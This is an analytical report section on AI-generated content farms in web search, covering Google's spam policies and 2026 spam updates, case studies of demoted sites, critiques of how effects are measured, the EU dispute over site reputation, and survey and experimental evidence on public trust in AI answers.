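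The examples in Google's spam policies include using generative AI to make many pages without adding value, combining text from other pages, and setting up several sites to hide the scale of an operation. Ward's 1,800 articles on Exceljet's topics would probably fit the first example.

The rule on expired domains covers people who buy a lapsed domain and fill it with low-value pages to exploit its old reputation. Google's example is a former medical site that becomes a casino site. The requirement that the domain has lapsed limits the rule's reach. Brown Brothers Media bought working publications, and most of the older AI-dominant domains in Bing's results had also been active before they switched to AI-generated text. Google would have to act against such sites mainly under the rule on scaled content.

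Site reputation abuse means publishing third-party pages on an established site mainly so that the site's reputation will lift them in the rankings. Google gives the example of payday loan reviews on an educational site. It began enforcing its policy against the practice on 5 May 2024. The tactic works because Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. The same presumption may help explain why Causal's copied articles did well while SE Ranking's test sites failed.

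On 15 May 2026 Google made explicit that its spam policies also apply to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, its more extensive AI search. The clarification added no new rules (PPC Land, 2026), but whether the policies covered AI Overviews had been unclear since the feature expanded in 2024. Companies had been getting into AI Overviews with lists in which they ranked themselves first. In June, Gary Illyes of Google confirmed that buying mentions to appear in AI Overviews is spam, according to Peña de Luna (2026) in *Google closes the November Core Update and announces the December one*.

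Effective enforcement can come years after a rule. Google launched Penguin, its first large automated measure against paid links, in 2012, but did not fully deploy SpamBrain against them until December 2022. PPC Land expects detection of fake brand mentions to develop slowly too.

### What enforcement does to a site

Google's automated spam systems run continuously. A site that they identify as spam may rank lower or disappear from the results, and its owner receives no message. According to Google's guidance, if the owner cleans up the site, its ranking may improve once the systems have learned "over a period of months" that it complies. A spam update is an announced improvement to these systems. In *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), the search consultancy GSQi compares such updates to patches for spam that the systems have been missing.

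A manual action follows a review by Google's staff. The site's owner receives a notice in Search Console, Google's free service for tracking a site's performance in search, and can ask Google to reconsider.

Google's publisher policies also bar Google-served ads from pages that violate its spam rules, as Rijo notes. Since December 2024, Google has rejected ads that lead to destinations it removed from search by manual action. The ban on Google-served ads has limited effect because most AI-dominant sites do not use AdSense.

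Announced updates are only part of enforcement. SE Ranking's 20 test sites lost their rankings around February 2025, but Google's list of updates shows no spam update between late December 2024 and late August 2025. Google's continuously running filters or its ordinary ranking systems probably removed the sites.

### Google's figure of 45%

Google's main claim about the effectiveness of its enforcement dates from the March 2024 changes. In *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), the company predicted a 40% reduction in "low-quality, unoriginal content in search results". On 26 April it said the reduction was 45%.

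The post attributes the forecast to "our evaluations" but does not describe them. Google could have counted individual results, searches with at least one bad result, or scores from its paid raters, and each would give a different percentage.

The baseline is also unclear. Google expected the 40% reduction to come from the March update and its "previous efforts" combined, and it had begun tuning its ranking systems against unoriginal pages in 2022. The 45% therefore probably covers about two years of work, and the post does not separate out the March update's contribution. The post does not give the starting level either. A 45% cut would leave 5.5% of results low-quality if the share started at 10%, but 1.1% if it started at 2%. Google also gave no margin of error and no estimate of how many good pages lost their places in the results.

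Over the same period, the outside study of data voids and warning banners found almost no change in the average quality of the domains that Google returned. This does not support a large improvement, but it does not refute Google's figure, because a domain's reputation is different from a page's originality.

Google (2023) reported that SpamBrain had found five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and that more than 99% of visits from its search were "spam-free". The first figure could reflect more spam, better detection or both. The second is a share of visits, so it mostly reflects popular searches and barely reflects the narrow queries that content farms target. Google handles billions of searches a day, so even 1% could mean millions of visits to spam.

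### The spam updates of 2026

| Spam update | Start | Duration | Days since the previous update began |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 24 March | 19.5 hours | 210 |
| June | 24 June | 2 days, 1 hour | 92 |
| August | 18 August | 2 days, 16 hours | 55 |
| September | 24 September | 13 days, 16 hours | 37 |

Google did not name a target for any of these spam updates or reveal how many searches they affected. Peña de Luna writes that the June update targeted link spam, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) lists link spam among the things it did not target. Google called the June update "a normal spam update".

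The best-documented case from August is AI Pick, a Japanese product-advice site. Its operator, who writes as AIUU, published the site's search data in *スパムアップデートで表示95%減* (2026). The site had posted about 7,000 AI-generated articles in under a year, as many as 49 a day in December 2025. Many were first-hand accounts of products and television dramas, describing experiences that nobody could verify.

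From 14 to 18 August, the site appeared in Google's results an average of 4,433 times a day. On 21 August, when the rollout ended, it appeared 280 times, and the daily average for September was 192. Clicks fell from about 130 a day to six or seven. The average position fell only from 9.6 to 12.1, because Search Console calculates it from the searches in which a page still appears. Most of the pages had evidently dropped out of the results rather than moved down.

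The site received no manual action. AIUU cites an earlier decline as a warning sign, from 3,841 appearances a day in April to 1,635 in June. But by mid-August the site had recovered to above its April level, so the August collapse did not continue that decline. The size and timing of the collapse make the spam update by far the most likely cause.

AIUU deleted 492 articles in late August. In late October and early November it marked 5,029 others "noindex", an instruction to search engines not to list a page. On 22 November it checked a sample of 40 of these and found only five still in Google's index. Appearances in search results had fallen further, to 117 a day. AIUU reports no sign of recovery after three months, but most of the clean-up was only four weeks old, too recent to test Google's guidance that recovery takes months.

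GSQi describes four other sites without naming them. One, on a subject where bad advice could do serious harm, disappeared from search results for more than 200,000 queries. Its pages for many countries were built from templates and filled out with AI-generated text. An Amazon affiliate site lost more than 14,000 queries. Software had assembled its product pages from Amazon's data, and a detector scored most of the text at the bottom of those pages as at least 97% likely to be AI-generated. A third site, which had over 250,000 pages and redirected visitors to riskier sites, dropped or disappeared for nearly 25,000 queries. The last had 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85% of them made from templates.

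Lost queries are a poor measure of lost visitors because a query that nobody types counts as much as a popular one. GSQi also reports AI-generated text on only two of the four sites, so the cases fit an update aimed at mass-produced pages that add little, whether or not AI wrote them, better than one aimed at AI text alone. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relays the common view that the update targeted mass-produced AI text.

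### What the falls can show

GSQi found its sites because they had fallen in search or because their owners asked for help, and AIUU had no reason to write until after the collapse. Such cases show what kind of site the update can hit, but not how many similar sites escaped. If the web had 10,000 farms like AI Pick, the four case studies would look the same whether the update had removed 100 of them or 9,000.

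A larger study by SE Ranking compared the top ten results for 100,000 US keywords on 17 and 22 August. *The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that 16.71% of the pages in the top ten fell below position 100, compared with 9.2% over a similar stretch in July. At the July rate, more than half of the August disappearances would have happened anyway. SE Ranking did not examine which pages or domains had disappeared, so some of the extra losses may have been good pages. The comparison also uses only one July window, so it is hard to tell how much the rate varies when Google has not announced an update.

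Peña de Luna, who works at a Spanish search agency, applied a similar test to eight client projects with 946 ranked keywords. In the week of the August update, 10.8% of the keywords in the top ten dropped out, compared with 5.6% the week before. Most of the difference came from one project about events, where the loss rate rose from 9.3% to 33.7%. Without that project, the rate rose from 5.1% to 7.4%, a difference that chance could explain.

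For the September update, Peña de Luna published the method before seeing the results. A keyword counted as lost only if it was outside the top ten when the rollout ended and still outside a week later. During the rollout, an average of 6.8% of top-ten keywords dropped out each day, nearly four times the normal rate, but most came back. Three weeks after the start, 14 of 391 keywords (3.6%) were still out, compared with 11 of 377 (2.9%) in a normal period of the same length. A difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Measuring only on 4 October, the worst day, would have suggested that the update had removed a quarter of the rankings.

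The sample consists of an agency's clients, so it probably includes few content farms. The results suggest that the updates did not affect most ordinary business sites, though the sample is small and covers only Spain. The results cannot show how many content farms lost their rankings.

Rank-tracking software also introduces errors. In early November, it placed the main keyword of one of Peña de Luna's clients at position 40, while Search Console showed an average position of 1.5 and about 70 clicks a day. By then, Google was giving some trackers altered results. During the August 2025 update, Google removed a setting that the tools relied on, which made the end of the rollout almost impossible to track, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025).

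Spam updates often overlap with other ranking changes, which makes their effects hard to separate. Google started the March 2024 spam update and a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems, on the same day. In 2026 a core update began two days after the March spam update ended. The best-known removals also happened close to updates. Causal's traffic collapsed in late 2023, just after a core update, and the Brown Brothers sites disappeared from Google while the September 2026 spam update was running. Manual actions are still the most likely explanation for both, but the dates alone cannot rule out the updates.

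### What a sound study would need

Researchers would have to choose the sites before an update, using a test that has nothing to do with rankings. They could take several thousand sites that a detector classes as AI-dominant and have people judge, without seeing any traffic data, which of them exist mainly to catch search traffic. Each farm would need a comparison site of similar age, size, subject and number of links. The study would then compare the change in the two groups:

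effect = (F₁ / F₀) / (C₁ / C₀) − 1

F₀ and F₁ are the number of times the farms appeared in search before and after the update, and C₀ and C₁ are the same counts for the comparison sites. In a hypothetical case where the farms fell from 100,000 appearances to 40,000 and the comparison sites from 100,000 to 80,000, the effect would be 0.4 / 0.8 − 1, or −50%. Comparing only the farms' appearances before and after would give −60%, which overstates the effect.

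The before period should cover several weeks to show normal variation, and the after period should start at least a week after the rollout ends. Sites that close must stay in the sample as zeros, or the worst-hit farms would drop out of the result. Search Console is the best source for counting appearances in search results, but only site owners can see its data, and farm owners have little reason to share it. A study using rank trackers would need to check them against Search Console for at least some sites.

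Studies of spam updates are becoming harder to time because the interval between updates shrank from 92 days to 37 during 2026. Google has begun to announce some changes in advance, including its December 2026 core update, partly to comply with British competition rules. Similar notice of spam updates would let researchers choose their samples before an update begins. Google could measure an update's effect more easily than anyone else by withholding it from a random share of searches, and could publish the difference.

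### Sites demoted by mistake

Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, warned that any update may cause "collateral damage" to sites that do not spam. Google's researchers have published error rates for their system against networks of video channels, but Google's announcements of the 2026 spam updates contain no comparable figure for websites.

Low-value pages might hold back good sections of the same site. In one of GSQi's cases, the site with 1.5 million pages lost rankings across all sections, although it also had what looked like genuine contributions from users. *Google Says Old Low-Value Pages May Affect Site Recovery* (Southern, 2026) reports Mueller's statement that Google's systems may go on judging a site by its old low-value pages.

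AIUU ran into the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It used software to look for invented product experiences in 7,000 articles by searching for phrases such as "I used". The software also flagged reviews of products that the operator really had used, so AIUU had to add exceptions to keep them.

The owner of a wrongly demoted site has few remedies. Owners can ask Google to reconsider manual actions, but Google gives no notice of demotions by its automated systems, and owners cannot appeal them. They can only look for something to fix and wait months. The wait harms an honest publisher far more than a farm, whose owner can cheaply start again on a new domain.

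### The European dispute over site reputation

Google's rule on site reputation has met the strongest official objection. Many publishers earn money from pages that commercial partners supply, such as coupon sections and sponsored reviews. In November 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on how the largest online platforms must behave, to examine whether Google was giving publishers fair and non-discriminatory access to its search engine. The Commission's monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting news media and other publishers under the rule, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels opens probe into Google 'demoting' some publishers in search results* (2025).

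Google risked a fine of up to 10% of its parent company's worldwide revenue. In May 2026 it offered changes to settle the case, as The Next Web reported in *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). It announced the outcome on 28 August in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have not affected results shown to people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). There, Google may instead treat the section concerned as separate from its host site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Elsewhere, Google can still demote the pages directly.

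Google says it remains concerned that too broad a reading of the DMA would stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. ITIF, a US technology think tank, makes a similar case in *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) and gives the example of a reputable medical site that hosts a poor page promoting online casinos. A patient who trusts the site cannot know that someone else wrote the page.

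Publishers also have a reasonable case. A newspaper's coupon section may be useful to readers and help pay for reporting, and Google, which decides whether the section counts as abuse, also controls much of the paper's traffic. Google's guidance now describes what its reviewers look at, such as whether the design matches the host site, who takes responsibility for the text, and whether the same page appears elsewhere. Google would probably accept a well-labelled section with coupons the publisher helps to choose, but would probably act against an unsigned article that sells cannabis oil on a business site and can't be reached from the home page.

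The two sides disagree mainly about whether Google should penalise such pages or only remove the ranking advantage they get from the main site. The European arrangement only removes the advantage, which fits Google's own description of the harm. Google says that separation is not automatic and that a separated section does not lose the main site's ranking signals immediately, so bad pages may stay visible for longer in Europe. On the other hand, European publishers now get quicker answers to reconsideration requests, with fuller reasons, and can take disputes to mediation.

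The arrangement also creates a natural experiment, because a manual action affects only the British results. Researchers could compare where the same page ranks for users in Ireland and in Britain before and after the action to measure how much the penalty lowers its rank beyond the effect of ordinary ranking, at least for this rule. Google's rules on scaled content and expired domains have not changed in Europe, so the dispute does not change how Google treats most content farms.

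### Bing and Kagi

In February 2026, Bing and Google both indicated that making separate versions of pages for AI crawlers counts as cloaking, a form of manipulation in which a site shows search engines something different from what readers see.

In the three months after the August update, Bing sent AI Pick about 33 clicks a day, five times as many as Google. AIUU gives no Bing figures from before the update, so Bing may also have reduced the site's traffic. Still, the gap fits the audits, in which Bing ranked AI-dominant sites almost as high as others. AIUU later hid 156 articles from Google alone, because people were still finding them through Bing.

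Kagi, a small search engine, relies on user reports to find AI slop. *Introducing SlopStop* (2025), which announced the system, defines slop as deceptive or low-value AI-generated content made to manipulate rankings or attention. Users click an icon beside a result to report it, and Kagi reviews each report, usually within a week. If a domain is mostly AI-generated, typically meaning more than 80% of its pages, Kagi labels it and moves it down the results. On a mixed domain, Kagi labels the AI-generated page but does not change its rank. Anyone can also report that a site is not slop, which leads to a second review, according to Kagi's documentation.

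Kagi's test is simpler and more open than Google's. Kagi defines slop by its purpose and value, but the 80% threshold counts only how much of a site a model wrote. A plumber's site made up of helpful AI-generated pages could be moved down, while a farm that keeps a quarter of its pages human-written would not be. The test also depends on Kagi's ability to recognise text from new models.

A one-week review is fast enough to stop even a very successful farm before it covers its costs, which would take about two weeks. But the week starts only when a user reports the site, and people are unlikely to report fluent pages that they do not recognise as AI-generated. Kagi planned to compile the reports into a large dataset of AI slop domains and train its own detector on it. Neither its launch post nor its documentation states how many sites it has moved down, how often it reversed a decision, or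 whether its search results improved.

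## Surveys and experiments on trust

Bad pages in search results damage trust only if readers notice them. Studies therefore need to distinguish between people's trust in search engines, their trust in the information they find, and their ability to tell good pages from bad ones. A person can rely on Google every day and doubt half of what it returns, or believe an unreliable page. Most surveys measure trust in the information people find, and nearly all recent ones ask about AI answers rather than ordinary results.

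### Six beliefs about AI-generated text

Dolezal and colleagues, who estimated that about 35% of new web pages were AI-generated or AI-edited by mid-2025, also surveyed Americans about the effects of such text on the web. They recruited 853 people through Prolific, a paid research platform, and matched the sample to the US adult population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers then chose a way to measure each statement on archived pages and tested whether that measure correlated with the AI share from month to month.

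| Belief | Agreed | Measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People meet more false information | 75.1% | Share of factual claims refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| The range of ideas shrinks | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing becomes sanitised and cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles link to fewer outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
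| Texts get longer and emptier | 60.7% | How far a file compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | 83.0% | Overlap of three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the second and third beliefs passed the test. The belief that most people held, about style, did not, though counting shared three-letter sequences is a crude way to compare styles. The two positive results also call for caution, because the AI share rose through almost the whole period and would correlate with anything else that drifted in the same direction. The direct comparison gives stronger evidence for tone, where AI-generated and AI-edited pages scored 0.70 on average and other pages 0.34. For similarity of meaning, the scores were 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical, so pages within each group had very little in common.

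The published results for the 303 people who rated the statement on accuracy are 75.1% agreeing, 14.3% neutral and 20.6% disagreeing, which add up to 110%. The most likely error is that 10.6% was misprinted as 20.6%, but if the misprint is in the first number, agreement was about 65%.

The wording also encouraged agreement. An opening clause took the spread of AI content for granted, and the statement then read "I am encountering factually incorrect information and hallucinations more frequently". All six statements described a change for the worse, and people in surveys tend to agree with the statements they are given. "Hallucinations" usually means a chatbot's mistakes, so some people may have been thinking of ChatGPT rather than web pages.

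The sample, on the other hand, probably made the result a little too low. About 71% of participants used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 49% of US adults in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). Among participants who took a side, those who rarely used AI were more likely to agree with the six statements (88.3%) than regular users were (76.2%).

### How the researchers counted errors

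To measure accuracy, Dolezal and colleagues had a small OpenAI model extract up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people recruited on Prolific then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of that month's claims that they marked as refuted.

This test was too small to find much. Each checker took five pages, which makes at most 250 pages, and about a fifth of the assignments overlapped. Spread over 33 months, that leaves six or seven pages a month and about 30 claims. If h is the error rate on human-written pages, a the rate on AI-generated ones and s the AI share, the overall error rate is

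e = (1 − s) × h + s × a

If 10% of claims on AI-generated pages were wrong, compared with 5% on other pages, raising the AI-generated share from 0 to 35% would increase the overall error rate only from 5% to 6.75%. With 30 claims a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about four percentage points in either direction. Even if AI-generated pages did have twice the error rate, only about one study in ten would find a significant correlation. The researchers found no significant link, but their data can't rule out a substantial one.

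The measure also works poorly for content farms. AI Pick, the Japanese product site that collapsed in August 2026, published unverifiable accounts of using products. A checker would have to mark such claims as lacking evidence, which does not count as an error, and the model would often have skipped them because they aren't statistics or dates.

The sample covers all kinds of sites, with one page from each, so a content farm and a plumber's chatbot-written site count equally in the AI group. If farms make more errors than small businesses, the average hides the difference. The researchers also did not weight pages by how often people read them, whereas the survey respondents described what they come across. Both findings could be true if errors are no more common on the web as a whole but more common among the pages that reach people.

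### Trust in search and in AI answers

The two main series of surveys come from Pew Research Center and the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Pew draws its panel from random samples of US home addresses, so its results generalise to US adults with a known margin of error. In August 2025, Pew surveyed 5,153 people and asked those who had seen AI summaries how much they trusted the information in them (*Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*). It repeated the survey with 5,166 people a year later, and the newsletter Plainspoke (2026) reports the new trust figures.

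The Reuters Institute works with the polling company YouGov, whose online panels consist of people who signed up. The institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries and warns that such panels contain too many educated and politically active people. Its successor covers nine countries. The institute's separate Digital News Report (2026) covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette and The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* report its results on chatbots.

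| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2025 (Pew Research Center) | US adults who have seen AI summaries | Information in the summaries | 53% |
| Pew, August 2026 (Plainspoke) | US adults who have seen AI summaries | Information in the summaries | 58% |
| Six countries, mid-2025 (Reuters Institute) | People who have seen AI search answers | Those answers | 50% |
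| Nine countries, 2026 (Simon) | People who use AI for factual questions | The answers they get | 75% |
| 48 markets, 2026 (Press Gazette) | Everyone surveyed | Answers from AI chatbots | 20% |
| 48 markets, 2026 (The Decoder) | People who use chatbots | AI-generated news | 44% |

The trust figures range from 20% to 75% mostly because different people answered. People who use a tool by choice trust it more than people who have only heard of it, and in Britain, where few use chatbots for news, only 6% of all respondents trusted their answers. The answer options matter as well. Pew's 53% includes everyone with at least "some" trust, and only 6% trusted the summaries a lot. The Reuters Institute offered a neutral option, which a quarter to a third of people chose. Among the rest, roughly two thirds to three quarters trusted the answers, so its 50% doesn't indicate less trust than Pew's 53%.

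Only Pew has asked the same question of a comparable sample twice. Among US adults who have seen AI summaries, the share who trust them at least somewhat rose from 53% to 58% in a year, which is more than sampling error would usually produce. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 59% see the summaries often or extremely often, up from 45%, and that 83% have ever noticed one, up from 74%. If Pew put the trust question to everyone who had noticed a summary, the share of all US adults who have seen the summaries and trust them at least somewhat grew from about 39% to 48%.

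People seem to use these tools for convenience rather than because they trust them. In the nine-country survey, 64% named faster and easier answers as a main reason, and only 21% named more reliable information. According to Simon, people who use AI for information say they have cut back more on search engines than on news. Convenience explains this just as well as a loss of trust in Google would.

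Trust in news shows no single trend either. Across the 48 markets, it fell to 37%, the lowest since 2015, and concern about false or misleading information rose four points to 62% (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). In the United States, Pew found that trust in local and national news organisations was rising (Reed, *Americans’ trust in local and national news organizations increases*, 2026). AI-generated text spread in both periods and places, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of these changes.

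### Can readers tell?

Among Americans who get news from chatbots, 29% say they find it easy to tell what is true, 36% find it difficult and 34% are not sure, according to Plainspoke. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of the same group say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. This figure reflects only the errors people noticed, so it leaves out readers who believed every error they saw.

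Experiments on recognising AI-generated text give mixed results. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) showed about 4,600 people short self-descriptions like those on dating and job sites, and the participants did little better than guessing at which were AI-generated. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but a model can easily produce both, and the invented first-hand accounts on content farms include them.

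Practice greatly helps people recognize AI-generated text. In a 2025 experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, five people who often used ChatGPT for writing judged whether 300 articles were written by humans or AI, and their majority vote was wrong on one. Most readers of content farms, however, are not looking for signs of AI. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, only about 15% of respondents said they often or always suspect unlabelled AI use in news.

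Recognising that a machine wrote a page also doesn't tell readers whether the page is right, and to check that, people tend to search again. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true. Searching again is sensible when good pages exist, but it can backfire. Across five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024), people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources.

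The researchers attributed the effect to data voids. They collected their data before ChatGPT's release, so AI-generated pages played no part. The study is still probably the best experimental evidence that poor search results mislead people, and a content farm that covers thousands of narrow queries adds more such results. Whether this makes the effect larger depends on which pages the farm displaces, since an accurate AI-generated article could just as well fill the void with useful information.

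### What labels and warnings do

Labels could let readers discount AI-generated pages for themselves. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested such labels on headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. People were sceptical mainly because they assumed that a model had written the entire headline without human supervision.

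Toff and Simon (*Or they could just not use it?*, 2023) ran a similar test with whole articles that a model had actually written. Readers trusted the news less when it carried an AI label, although they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Most of this loss of trust disappeared when the article also listed its sources.

Publishers therefore lose readers' trust by disclosing their use of AI, and can avoid that loss by hiding it behind an invented author. The surveys point to the same incentive to hide AI use. In the 2025 Reuters Institute report, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 62% with news made entirely by people. Brown Brothers Media had good commercial reasons to promise its advertisers human editorial oversight. A voluntary label would mostly reach readers of honest sites and make them doubt accurate text.

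Dolezal and colleagues worry about a wider version of this effect, in which people who cannot tell AI-generated text from human writing start to discount everything they read online. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper, that suggests a more complicated response. The researchers worked with the newspaper to show randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, then tracked the visits and subscriptions of these readers and a control group.

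Readers who got the treatment became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.3 standard deviations, and trusted news slightly less, by 0.1. Their trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself also fell, but their daily visits to its site rose 2.5% in the days that followed. Five months later, 1.1% more of them were still subscribers. This cut cancellations by about a third, which implies that only around 3% of subscribers would otherwise have left.

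Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. When fakes become common, a reader's trust in any given item falls, but a source that checks its facts becomes more valuable relative to the alternatives. The reader's choice depends on the gap between sources, which can widen while trust in all of them declines. On this account, falling trust in a survey would be a poor predictor of what people will do next.

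The result may not generalize. The participants already read, and mostly paid for, a respected newspaper, and the treatment concerned images rather than articles. Someone searching for a recipe or a plumbing fix has no subscription to fall back on and often doesn't know any of the sites in the results. Still, the study suggests that well-known names gain value as fakes spread, which would benefit good newspapers as well as operators who buy an old title and fill it with AI-generated text.

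### Two events that were not there

On the evening of 31 October 2024, thousands of people lined O'Connell Street in Dublin for a Halloween parade that nobody had organised. The police asked them to go home. The false claim came from a listing on My Spirit Halloween, an events site run from Pakistan that earned money from advertising. The owner apologised and denied that it was a hoax, saying his team had posted the event by mistake. He said the site ranked well on Google. The claim then spread through social media to people who had never searched for it.

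News reports presented the parade as a product of AI. The site did use AI tools, but a model may not have invented the event, since a person copying last year's listing could have made the same mistake. Either way, the site fits the definition of a content farm because it has many cheaply made pages written to catch searches. A weak page could rank well for a query as narrow as a Halloween parade in Dublin, with no real parade to compete with it.

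AI's role is clearer in a case from Tasmania, though the link to content farms is weaker. In January 2026 Australian media reported that tourists were arriving in Weldborough, a tiny settlement in the north-east, to look for hot springs that don't exist. An AI-generated article on a tour company's website had recommended them. The company had outsourced its marketing, and the owner said he normally checked such posts but had missed this one. The local hotel received several calls a day about the springs, and people came in to ask the way.

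That company sells real tours and published the article to attract people planning a trip. Content farms also publish articles to attract visitors, but this site's income did not depend on advertising or volume. How each visitor found the article is unclear. Anyone who searched for the springs by name to check that they existed would have found another data void, because nobody writes pages about a village's lack of hot springs.

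Both stories became news because the people misled turned up in one place. Someone who follows bad advice on a drug interaction or a tax deadline does so at home, and may never learn which page was wrong. The two cases show that people can believe a page from a little-known site when the claim is harmless and easy to act on, but they don't show how often AI-generated pages mislead people.

### How much of this concerns content farms

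The audits show that AI-dominant sites appear in search results, and the Dublin case shows that a farm's page can mislead thousands of people, but any effect on public trust is an assumption. Neither Pew nor the Reuters Institute asked people about content farms. Respondents who trust AI summaries may be judging their convenience, the search engine's brand, or a chatbot they use at work. Those who complain of false information may mean social media posts or politicians.

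The experiments leave the same gap, because they changed labels, headlines or photographs. A direct test would show participants real search results but, for a random half of them, replace a better page with a farm's article without telling anyone. Researchers could then measure what each group believed, how much they trusted the search engine, and whether they noticed anything wrong. If farms mislead people without being noticed, the group shown the farm's article would have less accurate beliefs but trust the search engine just as much, so a trust survey would not detect the harm.
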